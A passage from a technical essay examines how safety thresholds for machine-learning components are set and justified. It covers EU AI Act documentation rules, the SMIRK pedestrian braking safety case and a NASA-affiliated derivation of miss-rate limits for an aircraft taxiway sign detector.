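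The European Parliament and Council expect the sector laws to incorporate requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15 "in due course". These include the documentation duty in Article 11, so the sector laws may eventually require documentation too. In civil aviation, the European Commission must take the high-risk requirements "into account" when it makes detailed rules about AI safety components, which leaves it considerable discretion over what aircraft manufacturers must document.

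The 2026 amendment moved machinery into Section B as well. The Commission must now add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the requirements in the Act and apply by 2 August 2028. The depot shuttle would probably count as either a road vehicle or a machine. In both cases its developer would follow sector law, and the Act would not directly require an Annex IV file.

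### Later dates and late standards

The European Parliament and Council postponed the start of the documentation duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. They left the design-choice and trade-off items in Annex IV unchanged. Small and medium-sized companies could already give the information in a simplified manner, and the amendment extends this option to somewhat larger firms called small mid-caps. The Commission must produce a form for this, which notified bodies must accept. How fully a small firm has to explain a trade-off may therefore depend on how much space the form provides.

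Two other changes could matter more. First, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where existing product laws already give equivalent protection, so that particular duties in Articles 9 to 15 need not apply in full. This could reduce the documentation duty for medical devices, although the overall level of protection may not fall. Second, a provider that lawfully puts one unit on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The amendment doesn't specify whether retraining a model on new data, which can invalidate the reason for a threshold, counts as a significant change.

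The main reason for the delay was the lack of harmonised standards, which are European standards whose requirements a product can meet to be presumed to conform with the law. The Commission requested standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, accuracy and robustness. In July 2026 legislators still described work on the standards as delayed. Wolny and colleagues expect such standards to supply specific tests and threshold values, but note that the Commission's request doesn't state how detailed the standards must be.

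Providers have more to explain until harmonised standards are available. A provider that has applied such standards lists them in the file, while one that has not must describe in detail how it met the requirements. Once the standards arrive, many providers will probably cite a clause instead of giving a reason, which is reasonable only if the clause was written for a comparable system.

### General-purpose models

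Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way to show compliance. Its safety and security chapter applies to companies whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, such as helping someone build biological weapons. For each such risk, signatories must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. Signatories may define other acceptance criteria where tiers don't suit a risk. They must justify how their tiers or criteria ensure that the risk is acceptable, and they must include a safety margin.

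Before release, the developer must give the AI Office a report with detailed reasons why the model's risks are acceptable. The report must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. This is much closer to a safety case than anything in Annex IV, under which a provider of recruitment software never has to state explicitly what would make its justification fail.

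The Code has weaker legal force, however. The European Parliament and Council say codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and carry no presumption of conformity, though providers may rely on a code that the Commission has found adequate.

Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model for systemic risks, in addition to testing it themselves. They may skip the independent tests if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early for evaluators and found none suitable. Because the developer still chooses the tiers, an outside team might establish that a model is well below a tier without having any say in where that tier is set.

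## SMIRK: a pedestrian braking system with a public safety case

Few outsiders see a complete safety case for a learned component, so it is hard to know how well developers record their reasons in practice. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents one for SMIRK, an automatic emergency brake for pedestrians built by Swedish companies and researchers in a two-year project. The team followed all six AMLAS stages, produced all 34 artefacts, and released the code, the safety evidence and 185 GB of images. They believe this is the first complete application of AMLAS published by anyone outside the group that invented it.

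SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator. Its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions the team designed it for, is a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. RISE, the research institute that hosts the code, tells users never to install it in a real vehicle. The safety case covers only the risks that machine learning introduces. RISE assumes that the rest of the development meets ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, and offers no assurance for the outside software tools.

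### How SMIRK decides to brake

SMIRK uses radar to track objects ahead and calculates the time to collision, which is the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. When that time falls below four seconds, SMIRK passes the latest camera image to YOLOv5s, a neural network that draws boxes around pedestrians and gives each box a confidence score. If YOLOv5s finds a pedestrian, a second network, the anomaly detector, checks whether the object resembles the training images. It compresses the picture of the object and rebuilds it. The rebuilding is less accurate for unfamiliar objects, so a large error suggests that the object may not be a pedestrian. If the object passes this check and a final check against simple rules, such as that pedestrians must be on the ground, SMIRK brakes at full power.

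The team's hazard analysis identified two dangers. SMIRK could miss a pedestrian, which carries a high risk of death, but the driver can still brake. It could also brake for no good reason, which the team calls ghost braking. That can be fatal too, and the driver cannot counteract it.

These ratings are a sensible reason to be stricter about ghost braking. A driver whose emergency brake misses a pedestrian is in much the same position as a driver whose car has no emergency brake, while ghost braking creates a new danger. Still, an emergency brake matters most when the driver is not paying attention, and an inattentive driver can't easily make up for a miss. The ODD also excludes other traffic, so nobody could run into the back of the car. Borg and colleagues do not explain how ghost braking would kill anyone there. They set no maximum frequency for either hazard, so they had no numerical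 risk target for calculating the detector's limits.

### Four seconds to collision

Borg and colleagues took the four-second figure from PeVi, an earlier pedestrian detection system whose architecture SMIRK follows, and confirmed it during a research stay in Luxembourg. They say they also checked it by calculating braking distances at different speeds, but they do not show the calculation.

At 70 km/h a car travels 19.4 m a second, so it is 78 m from a stationary pedestrian four seconds before impact. If it brakes at 7 m/s², a plausible figure for hard braking on dry asphalt, it stops in 19.4² ÷ (2 × 7) = 27 m, with 51 m to spare. Even at 2.5 m/s² it would stop just in time. The margin may be smaller in the simulator, where a car travelling at 67 km/h stopped 16 m short of a stationary pedestrian. The 78 m figure may explain why several of SMIRK's requirements apply within 80 m, but Borg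 and colleagues give no reason for that distance.

A braking-distance check can only show that the four-second threshold is early enough. A car braking at 7 m/s² could start 1.4 seconds before the collision and still stop in time. Braking later would give the driver more time to react and the pedestrian more time to leave the road, and so avoid some needless emergency stops. SMIRK's main safety requirement is to brake "if and only if" a collision is imminent, but Borg and colleagues never explain why four seconds counts as imminent when two or three might be enough.

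### Where the 93% came from

SMIRK must identify pedestrians within 80 m with 93% accuracy. Borg and colleagues say they reused this figure from an AMLAS example and then validated it empirically, first in a feasibility analysis and later in testing.

Hawkins and colleagues give no reason for the 93% figure, but they cite a source for the example. They cite the same reference for a rule about the size of bounding boxes, and that rule appears word for word in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020), so that paper is almost certainly the source. It contains no 93% requirement, and its experimental results don't suggest one either. Its detector had a miss rate of 29%, averaged over a range of false-alarm levels, for pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall.

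None of the three publications derives the figure. The SMIRK team's tests could show that the detector reaches 93%, but not that 93% is safe enough. An illustrative number in a guidance document became a requirement in a safety case because it was available and the detector could meet it.

Gauerhof and colleagues do give reasons for their numbers. Their self-driving car must identify pedestrians 50 m before a crossing because they say it needs about that distance to stop comfortably from 60 km/h. They assume that comfortable braking reduces the speed by roughly 20 km/h each second, which would stop the car in three seconds and 25 m. Either the 50 m includes something they do not mention, such as time to reach a decision, or the calculation is wrong. Readers can spot this discrepancy only because the paper states the braking rate.

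They also say that the detector should not miss a pedestrian in more than one frame in five, because the next component in the car ignores changes lasting a single frame. The SMIRK team adapted this limit to require that, in 99% of sequences of five images, the detector misses a pedestrian at most once. But the original camera records 30 images a second and SMIRK uses 10, so five images now cover half a second instead of a sixth. Borg and colleagues also do not describe any component in SMIRK that ignores single-frame changes. A single miss by YOLOv5s probably still matters little, because the next image arrives a tenth of a second later, when the car has moved 2 m at most, but Borg and colleagues do not give this reason or any other.

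The SMIRK team had less trouble with a third number it took from Gauerhof and colleagues, who judged that an error of 50 cm in a pedestrian's position leaves a sufficient safety margin. Neither group explains why a 50 cm limit is safe enough, but SMIRK's largest error in testing was 12.8 cm, so a much tighter limit would not have changed the result.

### The limits on misses and false positives

SMIRK is allowed to miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 m and to produce at most 0.1% false positives per image within 80 m. Borg and colleagues say that a 2019 paper led by Jens Henriksson, a member of the team, inspired both requirements, but they do not explain the values. The 7% appears to be 100% minus 93%, in which case it has no better basis than the 93%. Strangely, the limit on misses is also no stricter near the car, where a miss leaves less time to recover.

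The much lower limit for false positives fits the hazard ratings, but the two percentages measure different things. A detector that draws boxes has no countable "true negatives", since every patch of field it leaves unmarked would be one, so the team counts false positives per image. This is a good reason, but counting per image makes the result depend on the mix of images. Of the 158,066 verification images within 80 m, only 5,880, or about 4%, show no pedestrian. The 0.1% limit allows 158 false positives, so a detector could mistake an object for a pedestrian in 2.7% of the images without one and still pass.

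### Three thresholds set by the team

The team tuned the confidence threshold on 27,843 images held back from the development data. They picked 0.448, which gave the trained detector a rate of 0.1% false positives per image, or about 28 in all. The rate they report equals the limit, although Borg and colleagues describe it as meeting the limit with a safety margin. Like the sample entry in AMLAS, their log omits the other side of the trade-off. It does not list the settings they rejected or how many pedestrians each would have missed.

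If the threshold of 0.448 included a margin, it was too small for new data. The detector alone produced 0.42% false positives per image in the developers' test and 0.21% in the later verification, both above the limit of 0.1%. One likely cause is that the only non-pedestrian object in the development data was a cylinder. The developers' test data contained spheres and cones, and the detector classified one as a pedestrian in about a tenth of the images that had no pedestrian within 80 m. SMIRK met the limit only after the team added the anomaly detector.

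The team chose an overlap of 0.5 between the predicted and true boxes as the test criterion, after discussing how closely the boxes should match and looking at visual examples. Borg and colleagues show two boxes that fail, with overlaps of 0.3 and 0.4. Each contains part of a real pedestrian, and they point out that braking would be correct if that person were in the car's path. Some "false positives" in the test results are therefore people SMIRK would be right to brake for, so the criterion is stricter than braking requires. Borg and colleagues give little reason for 0.5 beyond the team's discussion, but their examples let readers judge its effect.

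The anomaly detector rejects an object when its reconstruction error exceeds 0.004. The team chose this threshold so that the number of rejected images in the validation data would roughly equal the number of outliers, which were cylinders. The threshold therefore depends on how many cylinders the team included. With twice as many, the threshold would have been lower and the detector would have rejected more pedestrians, although the risk on the road would have been the same. Matching the totals also doesn't guarantee that the rejected images are the ones containing cylinders.

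### What the team gave up

YOLOv5 comes in several sizes, and larger versions are more accurate but slower. The team read the YOLOv5 developer's published speed tests and chose the small version, YOLOv5s, because they judged that it had the best balance of accuracy and speed for SMIRK. They then confirmed that it worked in their setup. They record no accuracy or speed figures for the alternatives, so a reader can't see how much accuracy they gave up.

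SMIRK must process at least 10 images a second, because the team judged that reacting any faster would barely shorten the total braking distance. That is reasonable, since a car at 70 km/h travels less than 2 m in a tenth of a second. The requirement allows 100 milliseconds per image, but in system tests the detector typically took 22 and never more than 52, so there may have been room for a larger and more accurate model.

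A second trade-off concerned how to choose among trained versions of the detector. Training software keeps the version that scores best on a "fitness function". By default, YOLOv5 bases 10% of that score on average precision at an overlap of 0.5 and 90% on the mean over ten overlaps from 0.5 to 0.95, which favours tight boxes. The SMIRK team used only average precision at 0.5. They gave up information about how well the boxes fit for a number that is easier to interpret, which they consider vital in a safety case. This seems a good trade-off because SMIRK only brakes.

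Borg and colleagues conclude from this more generally that the whole project team must agree on the function, because choosing it means making trade-offs. A team that accepts the default function also makes these trade-offs. Borg and colleagues note that a more elaborate function could also reward fairness between groups of pedestrians.

The anomaly detector involved two more trade-offs. At close range it could not reliably distinguish cylinders from pedestrians, probably because most training images showed people further away. The team compared using it at every distance with using it only beyond 10, 20 or 30 m. It was most accurate beyond 30 m, but a 30 m cutoff would have left SMIRK without the check for longer, so they chose 10 m. This is one of the better records in the file. It includes the options, the criterion, the plots and a known weakness, and lacks only an explanation of why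 10 m was a better compromise than 20 m.

The other decision was that a rejected object stays rejected, whatever later images show. The team's reason is that the ODD allows only one object at a time, so SMIRK cannot confuse a rejected cone with a pedestrian who appears beside it. This makes the rule workable but doesn't explain why one doubtful image should outweigh any number of clear ones. The rule makes ghost braking less likely, but a single mistake can make SMIRK ignore a pedestrian until the driver reacts or the car hits them. The rule is also hard to reconcile with the five-image limit, which assumes that a missed pedestrian will usually reappear in the next image.

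### Test results

The verification data, which the developers had not used, gave these results.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with more than one miss | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

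Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets every requirement, but it fails the one in the last row as written. That requirement allows more than one miss in at most 1% of sequences, and SMIRK passes only because the team used a limit of 3% in the results. They do not mention the difference, so it could be a mistake or a deliberate relaxation.

For the first row, the team divided correct detections by all images, including those without a pedestrian, so even a perfect detector would have scored 96.3%. On these data, a score of 93% means finding 96.6% of the pedestrians. With fewer images without a pedestrian, the same score would have meant finding a smaller share. Even if someone had derived the 93%, the derivation would no longer apply after this change of definition.

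The last two columns show that, within 80 m, the anomaly detector removed 307 false positives, nearly all of them simple shapes, but added 2,762 missed pedestrians, all within 50 m of the car. That is nine extra misses for each false positive removed. The trade-off might still be worthwhile, since the driver can compensate for a miss and the data contain far more pedestrians than other objects. But the team would have to argue that, and Borg and colleagues report the figures without weighing them against each other.

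The team also tested the whole system in the simulator. They reduced 2,430 possible combinations of pedestrian, distance, speed and angle to 25 scenarios that together cover every pair of conditions, and added 13 scenarios with simple shapes. They also repeated the scenarios with random variations of up to 10%. SMIRK never braked for a shape. In all 25 original pedestrian scenarios, it began braking at the first possible moment.

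In two of the 25 tests, the car still hit the pedestrian. Both count as passes because the team required SMIRK only to start emergency braking. One pedestrian began 15 m from the car, and SMIRK cut the speed from 11 m/s to about 3 m/s before the collision. The other began 20 m away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, which hit them at 15.99 m/s. No brake could have prevented that collision, but the car and pedestrian would have taken about a second to meet, and a second of full braking should reduce the speed by far more than 0.01 m/s. Borg and colleagues note that SMIRK "barely reduces the speed" but do not discuss it further.

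### The road worker

The average miss rate of 3.2% hides a failure that is visible in the published breakdown. The verification data contain three human figures, and across all distances the anomaly detector added 13 misses for the woman in business clothes, 203 for the child and 2,546 for the male construction worker.

Borg and colleagues don't give the miss rate for the construction worker within 50 m, but subtraction gives a good estimate. SMIRK missed 2,927 pedestrians in that range. The child accounts for 249 and the woman for at most 87, which leaves about 2,590 for the construction worker. Each pedestrian appears in roughly 29,000 of the images within 50 m, so SMIRK missed the construction worker in about 9% of his, which is above the 7% limit. Borg and colleagues call children the most troublesome group and show that SMIRK meets its limits for them. They record the difficulty with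 distant children in the log of erroneous behaviour but don't mention the construction worker there.

The likely explanation is the training data. The team had only eight human figures, and the simulated images vary so little that the team kept each figure in a single dataset. The detector and the anomaly detector were trained on a casually dressed man, a man in business clothes and a woman in business casual. The anomaly detector is meant to reject anything that doesn't look like its training images, and it seems to have sometimes rejected a man in work clothes. The team recorded its reason for separating the figures, which made the tests more trustworthy, but did not record that the separation also narrowed the training data.

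The team's requirements-to-data traceability matrix has a row for each of the 12 safety requirements on the component and a column for each of the 19 data requirements. A cross means that the data requirement at least partly addresses the safety requirement. The 7% limit on misses has one cross, for the requirement that the data include every type of pedestrian in the ODD. The cross explains nothing by itself, but it directs readers to the relevant data requirement. If they then check how the team divided the figures, they will see that the complete collection meets this requirement, while the development data contain three of the eight types.

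The same matrix does not link the 7% limit to the requirement to cover distances from 10 to 100 m, although the limit applies only within 50 m. The omission may be an oversight.

For the mix of men, women and children, the record is better. The team compared the data with Swedish accident statistics, in which women aged 20 or over make up 31% of pedestrians killed. They aimed for a similar mix but raised the women's share to 37.5% to reduce a possible gender bias. A reader can disagree with that choice because the comparison, the departure from it and the reason are all there. (With eight figures in equal numbers of scenarios, the team could only choose multiples of 12.5%.)

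### Inspections and separate testers

The system requirements and the data requirements each went through a Fagan inspection, a formal method of document review. Reviewers read each document alone, each from an assigned perspective, then met online two weeks later to go through the whole text and compare findings. The lead authors made the corrections, the reviewers who had raised each issue checked them, and every change is visible in the code repository's history. The inspection of the system requirements added two requirements, that SMIRK must identify pedestrians regardless of their size and that it must identify them regardless of their appearance. The construction worker's results call the second requirement into question.

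The safety case relies heavily on the inspections. The team cites them both as the validation results for the safety requirements and as the data requirements justification report. But under both headings, Borg and colleagues describe only how the inspections worked. They do not say whether any reviewer questioned the 93%, or what answer the reviewer received. All the reviewers worked in automotive research and development, which is a strength, but they came from the same organisations as the developers.

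Verification was more independent. Engineers from Infotiv led it, and they had taken no part in developing the detector, work led by another company, Semcon. Their data also exposed problems better. The anomaly detector added 2,762 misses within 50 m in the verification, compared with only 20 in the developers' own test. The verification team still concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements. For the system tests, the paper's first three authors decided that SMIRK had met the two main requirements, and all three worked for organisations that had helped develop the detector.

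### What an assessor could reconstruct

An assessor could reconstruct much of SMIRK's history from the public files. The instructions from RISE include a command that evaluates the detector at any confidence threshold the user enters. The assessor can therefore measure how many pedestrians SMIRK would miss at 0.3 or 0.6, figures that are missing from the development log. The scripts that generated the images are also public, so the assessor could add a construction worker to the training data and see whether the misses disappear.

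The assessor could not calculate the reasons for the 93%, the 7% or the 0.1%, because these figures depend on how much harm the team was prepared to accept. The assessor could do a new braking calculation to replace the missing one, as above, but could not know whether the team had assumed a dry road or considered a shorter time.

The restriction on pose would also need explaining. The original AMLAS example requires a component to identify people irrespective of their pose. The SMIRK team limited this to upright poses, so SMIRK is not designed to detect someone sitting or lying on the road, and Borg and colleagues don't explain why. They are open about the limits of their ghost braking tests. The simulator contains only the objects the team adds, and they tested ghost braking against only a handful of plain geometric shapes. All the shapes shared one simple radar signature, and the team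 acknowledges that more realistic signatures might have changed the system test results.

The assessor would find it especially hard to learn who accepted each number. Borg and colleagues report that the companies were very reluctant to have their names attached to anything that might suggest liability, and that legal discussions can completely stall a research project. To let the project go ahead, the team made each partner's contribution largely untraceable, a compromise that they say threatens the validity of their work. A company with a product on the road would have much more reason to keep such names out of a public file than SMIRK's partners did, because SMIRK will never carry a passenger.

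## An aircraft braking alert: calculating a threshold from a risk target

The SMIRK team borrowed most of its limits from earlier publications. Ganesh Pai, who works for the contractor KBR at NASA's Ames Research Center, instead calculates his from a risk target in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025). His example is a neural network that looks for No Entry signs while an aircraft taxis. When it finds one, a controller warns the crew that they are close to a restricted area, such as a one-way taxiway. The system can also brake automatically, but Pai leaves that function out. His paper covers only the requirements, so he doesn't train or test a network.

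### From a severity class to 2 in 10,000

Aviation engineers first list the ways a function can fail and grade the worst credible effect of each. The grade determines the risk target, which they call a quantitative safety objective and express as an average probability. It also determines the development assurance level, which sets how rigorous the development process must be and ranges from A for the most serious effects to E for no effect.

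By convention, the probabilities apply only to hardware. Engineers control software mistakes through a rigorous development process and leave them out of the calculation. A trained network fits this division badly. It contains no random element, since the same image always produces the same answer, but it will get some images wrong however carefully people develop it. Pai argues that it still has a failure probability because the images it receives vary. The chance that it fails on the next image is the sum of the probabilities of all the images it would get wrong. He acknowledges that including this figure in a fault tree departs from normal practice.

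The system and most of its numbers come from Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System*. They graded both the loss and the malfunction of the alert as "minor" because pilots look out for the signs anyway, and the alert is extra protection in case they are distracted. The minor class covers effects such as slightly smaller safety margins or a slightly higher crew workload, and its limit is 1 in 1,000 per flight hour.

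That reason depends on how airlines use the system. Schumann, in *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications*, describes three versions of a related sign classifier. The classifier needs level D, the level for minor failures, if it only announces signs to a pilot who is fully in charge, level C if it can also make emergency stops, and level A or B if the aircraft taxis autonomously. The figure of 1 in 1,000 is therefore valid only while crews keep looking for signs themselves. If they came to rely on the alert, the grade would be wrong even with the same software.

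Next, a fault tree divides the target among the parts that could cause the alert to malfunction, including the cockpit warning system, the controller, other hardware and the learned component. Pai corrects the earlier tree, which treated a missing alert as a loss of the alert function, because a working system can still fail to report a sign.

Based on an average flight of four hours, the whole alert is allowed 4 failures in 1,000 flights. The learned component is allowed 4 in 10,000, apparently a tenth of the total. An average flight passes two No Entry signs, so Pai halves the component's figure to 2 in 10,000 per taxi operation. He also calls this a probability per flight, which would be twice as strict. Pai keeps the earlier study's budgets "for convenience and comparison" and does not explain the component's share. He notes that a different budget would change the requirements but not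 the method.

### Twelve images in just over a second

The component uses a sequence of 12 images to decide whether a sign is present. Pai takes this number from the earlier study without repeating the derivation, but he lists the values behind it, so it can be roughly reconstructed. The network must detect a sign from up to 85 m away. An aircraft taxiing at 30 knots covers 15.4 m a second, so it travels 46 m during the 3 seconds the pilot needs to react, and braking at 6 m/s² takes another 20 m. That leaves 19 m, or 1.2 seconds, for detection, which is enough time for 12 images at ten images a second.

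The reconstruction also depends heavily on the braking rate. If the aircraft could manage only 3 m/s², perhaps on a wet taxiway, it would need 40 m to stop. The distance covered during the pilot's reaction time would bring the total to 86 m, leaving no time for detection. The braking rate is a maximum, so a safety case that used the 12 would need to explain why it is reasonable to count on that rate.

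### Six hits out of twelve

In each image, the network either finds the sign (a hit) or misses it. The component confirms a sign if at least 6 of the 12 images are hits, in any order, so it fails if there are 7 or more misses. The 6 is an operating threshold, while the 2 in 10,000 is a performance requirement on the whole component. Pai wants to know how often the network may miss the sign in a single image.

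He treats the images as 12 tosses of the same biased coin, each with a probability *p* of a miss. The chance of exactly *i* misses is then C(12, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(12 − *i*), where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to pick *i* images out of 12. The chance of failure is the sum of this expression from 7 to 12:

Pr(failure) = Σ C(12, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(12 − *i*), for *i* = 7, 8, …, 12.

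At a miss rate of 10%, the chance of exactly seven misses is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or about 0.000047. Eight misses add 0.000003, and the remaining terms are negligible. The total is about 5 in 100,000, a quarter of the target. This total is a recalculation, because Pai solves the formula with a graph and does not print the figure. He finds that the failure probability reaches 2 in 10,000 at a miss rate of about 12.4%, and the formula gives the same result.

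The limit is surprisingly insensitive to the target. The component fails only if seven misses coincide, so its failure probability rises roughly with the seventh power of *p*. By the same formula, a target a hundred times stricter would lower the limit only from 12.4% to about 6%. Halving the target, by giving the component a twentieth of the budget instead of a tenth, would lower it only to about 11%. But this insensitivity depends on treating the misses as independent, so that their probabilities can be multiplied.

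Pai derives the acceptable range carefully, but his choice within it is only an example. He selects, "say", a 10% miss rate, and gives no reason for requiring 6 hits when he also considers 5 and 7 acceptable. His limits for the miss rate, about 8.7% with 7 hits and 17.7% with 5, also look slightly too high, since the formula gives 8.3% and 17.2%.

Another of Pai's requirements is harder to interpret. It sets a "tolerable miss ratio" of 0.187 for each sequence, which is the average number of misses plus one standard deviation, divided by 12. That allows two misses in a sequence but not three. If the limit applies to every sequence, a network that exactly meets the 10% requirement would break it in 11% of sequences under Pai's model. If the limit applies to the average, it adds nothing, because the 10% requirement is already stricter. Pai does not explain why he adds one standard deviation.

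### How many test images

Testers can only estimate the network's true miss rate from a sample. Pai therefore limits the true rate, which he calls the generalisation error, to 12.4% and the rate in testing to 10%. The sample has to be large enough that a network with a true rate above 12.4% is very unlikely to have a test rate of 10% or less by luck.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, gives a sufficient size. If *ε* is the largest acceptable gap between the two rates and *δ* the accepted chance of a larger gap, then the number of samples *η* must satisfy

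*η* ≥ ln(2/*δ*) ÷ (2*ε*²).

The distance between the limits is 0.024. Pai halves it as a safety margin, so *ε* is 0.012, and he sets *δ* at 0.001. The test therefore needs at least 7.601 ÷ 0.000288 samples, which rounds up to 26,393. A network with a measured miss rate of 10% on that many samples would, with 99.9% confidence, have a true miss rate below 11.2%.

As in the stop-sign example from Kläs and colleagues, the inputs involve judgement. Pai chooses *δ* to match the order of magnitude of the safety objective. This is a weak reason, because *δ* is the chance that a test misleads the engineers, while the objective is the chance that an alert fails in an hour of flight. He gives no reason for halving the distance. Without the halving, about 6,600 samples would be enough.

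The formula also implies a trade-off that Pai does not discuss. If he had set the test limit at 12%, the network would have been easier to build, but with the same margin the team would have needed about 950,000 samples. A stricter limit on the network greatly reduces the number of samples needed. This would be a good reason for preferring 10% to 12%, and an engineer could explain it in a safety case in two sentences.

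Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution, so it requires more data than necessary. Pai mentions the normal approximation as a less pessimistic method, which gives roughly 6,800 samples with the same inputs. Both methods require the samples to be independent.

### The earlier choice of five hits

Dmitriev and colleagues had reached different numbers for the same system. According to Pai, they required 5 hits out of 12 and allowed a miss rate of up to 19%, using a Poisson distribution. He calls their justification for these choices weak, though he notes they acknowledged that a binomial distribution would be more precise.

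The binomial formula confirms his numbers. When 5 hits are required, the component fails if it has 8 or more misses. At a miss rate of 19%, the probability of this is about 4 in 10,000, twice the target. That figure equals the budget before it was halved to allow for two signs per flight, which may be a coincidence. Meeting the target of 2 in 10,000 with 5 hits would require a miss rate of at most 17.2%.

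The Poisson distribution describes the number of rare events when there is no fixed maximum. It comes close to the binomial when each event is very unlikely, but here each image has a 19% chance of a miss, and a 12-image sequence can't have more than 12 misses. The most obvious way to apply it, with an average of 2.28 misses per sequence, gives a failure probability of about 25 in 10,000. The earlier study presumably set up the calculation differently, but Pai does not describe how.

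A difference of two percentage points in the permitted miss rate would be small compared with the uncertainty in most of the inputs. Still, a reviewer who had only "5 hits, 19%" could not have found the error. The reviewer would also need the target, the sequence length and the distribution, and could then check the calculation in a few minutes.

### Twelve pictures of the same sign

The binomial model assumes that missing the sign in one image does not change the chance of missing it in the next. This is false on a taxiway, because the 12 images show the same sign, in the same light, through the same camera, within little more than a second. If the sun is shining straight into the lens, or the sign is dirty or half covered in snow, the network will probably miss it repeatedly. Majority voting over successive frames in the AMLAS guidance's pedestrian example has the same weakness.

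In the extreme case, the network either finds a sign in all 12 images or misses it in all 12. With a miss rate of 10%, the component then fails at one sign in ten, which is 500 times the target. Real images would fall somewhere between this and complete independence, but even a small departure from independence can make the calculation wrong. Suppose the network misses every image of one sign in 1,000 and 9.9% of the images of all the others. Its overall miss rate is still 10%, but the component fails at slightly more than one sign in 1,000, about five times as often as the target allows.

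A milder assumption is that each sign has its own miss rate, because some signs are harder to see than others. The next table keeps the average miss rate at 10% and varies only how much the rate differs between signs. Its figures come from the beta-binomial distribution, a common extension of the binomial for this situation, and not from Pai.

| Spread of miss rates between signs (standard deviation) | Correlation between two images of a sign | Failures per 100,000 signs (target: fewer than 20) |
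|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5 |
| 3 percentage points | 0.01 | 18 |
| 4.2 percentage points | 0.02 | 44 |
| 9.5 percentage points | 0.1 | 810 |
| Every sign always found or always missed | 1 | 10,000 |

A correlation of about 0.01 uses up the whole margin between 10% and 12.4%. Images of real signs very likely vary more than that correlation implies, because some signs are new and others faded, and some are seen at noon and others in rain at night.

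### Does the requirement meet the target "by construction"?

Pai raises the objection himself and agrees that the images are not independent, but he says he uses the model to specify requirements, not to verify them. Engineers must later test the real component on real, correlated sequences. He argues that the requirements meet the target "by construction" because he derived them from it mathematically. He adds that random behaviour lies between that of a component that is always right and one that is always wrong, so any component shown to meet the requirements will also meet the target.

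The reply works for the first of his ten requirements and its mirror image. Under the first, the component must fail to confirm a sign in fewer than 2 in 10,000 taxi operations. A component that passes this on representative sequences meets the target however its misses are distributed, only because the requirement is the target itself.

It does not work for the limit on single images. A network that misses 10% of images, all of them belonging to one sign in ten, satisfies that limit exactly and fails the target by a factor of 500. Random behaviour isn't the worst that a 10% miss rate allows, even if it lies between always right and always wrong. In the worst case, misses would arrive in groups of exactly seven, and the component would fail at about 17% of signs. To guarantee the target however misses cluster, the miss rate per image would have to be below about 0.012%, roughly a thousandth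 of Pai's 12.4%.

The limit isn't strictly necessary either. A network that missed every second image would have a miss rate of 50%, yet it would always deliver the six hits. So the 10% is best understood as a design goal for the people training the network, showing roughly how good it has to be if misses turn out to be nearly independent. That is much more useful than a number with no derivation, but a safety case couldn't use it alone as evidence that the risk target is met. The safety case would also have to state the independence assumption and give the result of the sequence test that compensates for it.

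Pai does not calculate how large a sequence test would have to be. If the component confirmed the sign in every one of about 15,000 independent approaches, testers could claim fewer than 2 failures in 10,000 with 95% confidence. His 26,393 test samples also have to be independent, so 12 frames from one approach can't count as 12 samples. If a team collected 26,393 separate approaches and kept all 12 images from each, it could test the first requirement directly, and a test with no failures would support that requirement with more than 99% confidence. But if the team took 26,393 images from only 2,200 approaches, a test with no failures would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 14 in 10,000, which is seven times the target.

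Pai also assumes that the miss rate stays constant over time. He concedes that it may change if the scenes in front of the camera change, and says engineers should consider how long they expect those conditions to remain stable.

### A single channel, with no false alarms

The design has one camera, one network and one controller in series, so a fault in any of them disables the alert. Pai chose this single-channel arrangement because it is the weakest. Its parts must meet stricter targets than they would with a backup channel, which makes the requirements conservative. For example, if there were two fully independent channels, each could miss 1.4% of signs and both would miss the same sign only 2 times in 10,000.

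This is a sensible reason for starting the calculation there, but a manufacturer would also have to explain why the aircraft shouldn't have a second channel. The ALARP test in British law requires this kind of explanation. A second channel would not remove the independence problem either, because two networks facing the same low sun might well miss the same sign.

Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) take this approach to obstacle detection on slow, unstaffed freight trains. They start with single detection channels and build up to a system of three independent two-channel modules and a voter. They conclude that the hazard rate becomes acceptable for specific applications "under certain not unreasonable assumptions". As in Pai's case, readers need those assumptions as much as the result.

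False alarms are the largest omission. In Pai's fault tree, a missed sign and a false report of one are two forms of the same malfunction and share one budget. He considers only occasions when a sign is present and assumes that nothing else in view could be mistaken for one, so he can give the whole budget of 2 in 10,000 to misses. He admits that this makes the requirements more optimistic than they should be.

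It also hides the trade-off in the confirmation threshold. Requiring fewer hits makes missed signs rarer and false alerts more common. The table below adds two invented figures, a false-positive rate of 4% per image and a ten-minute taxi, which is long enough for 500 separate sequences of 12 images. All the results are recalculated assuming independence.

| Hits required | Highest permitted miss rate per image | Missed signs per 100,000, at a 10% miss rate | False alerts per 100,000 taxi operations |
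|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17.2% | 0.3 | 3,200 |
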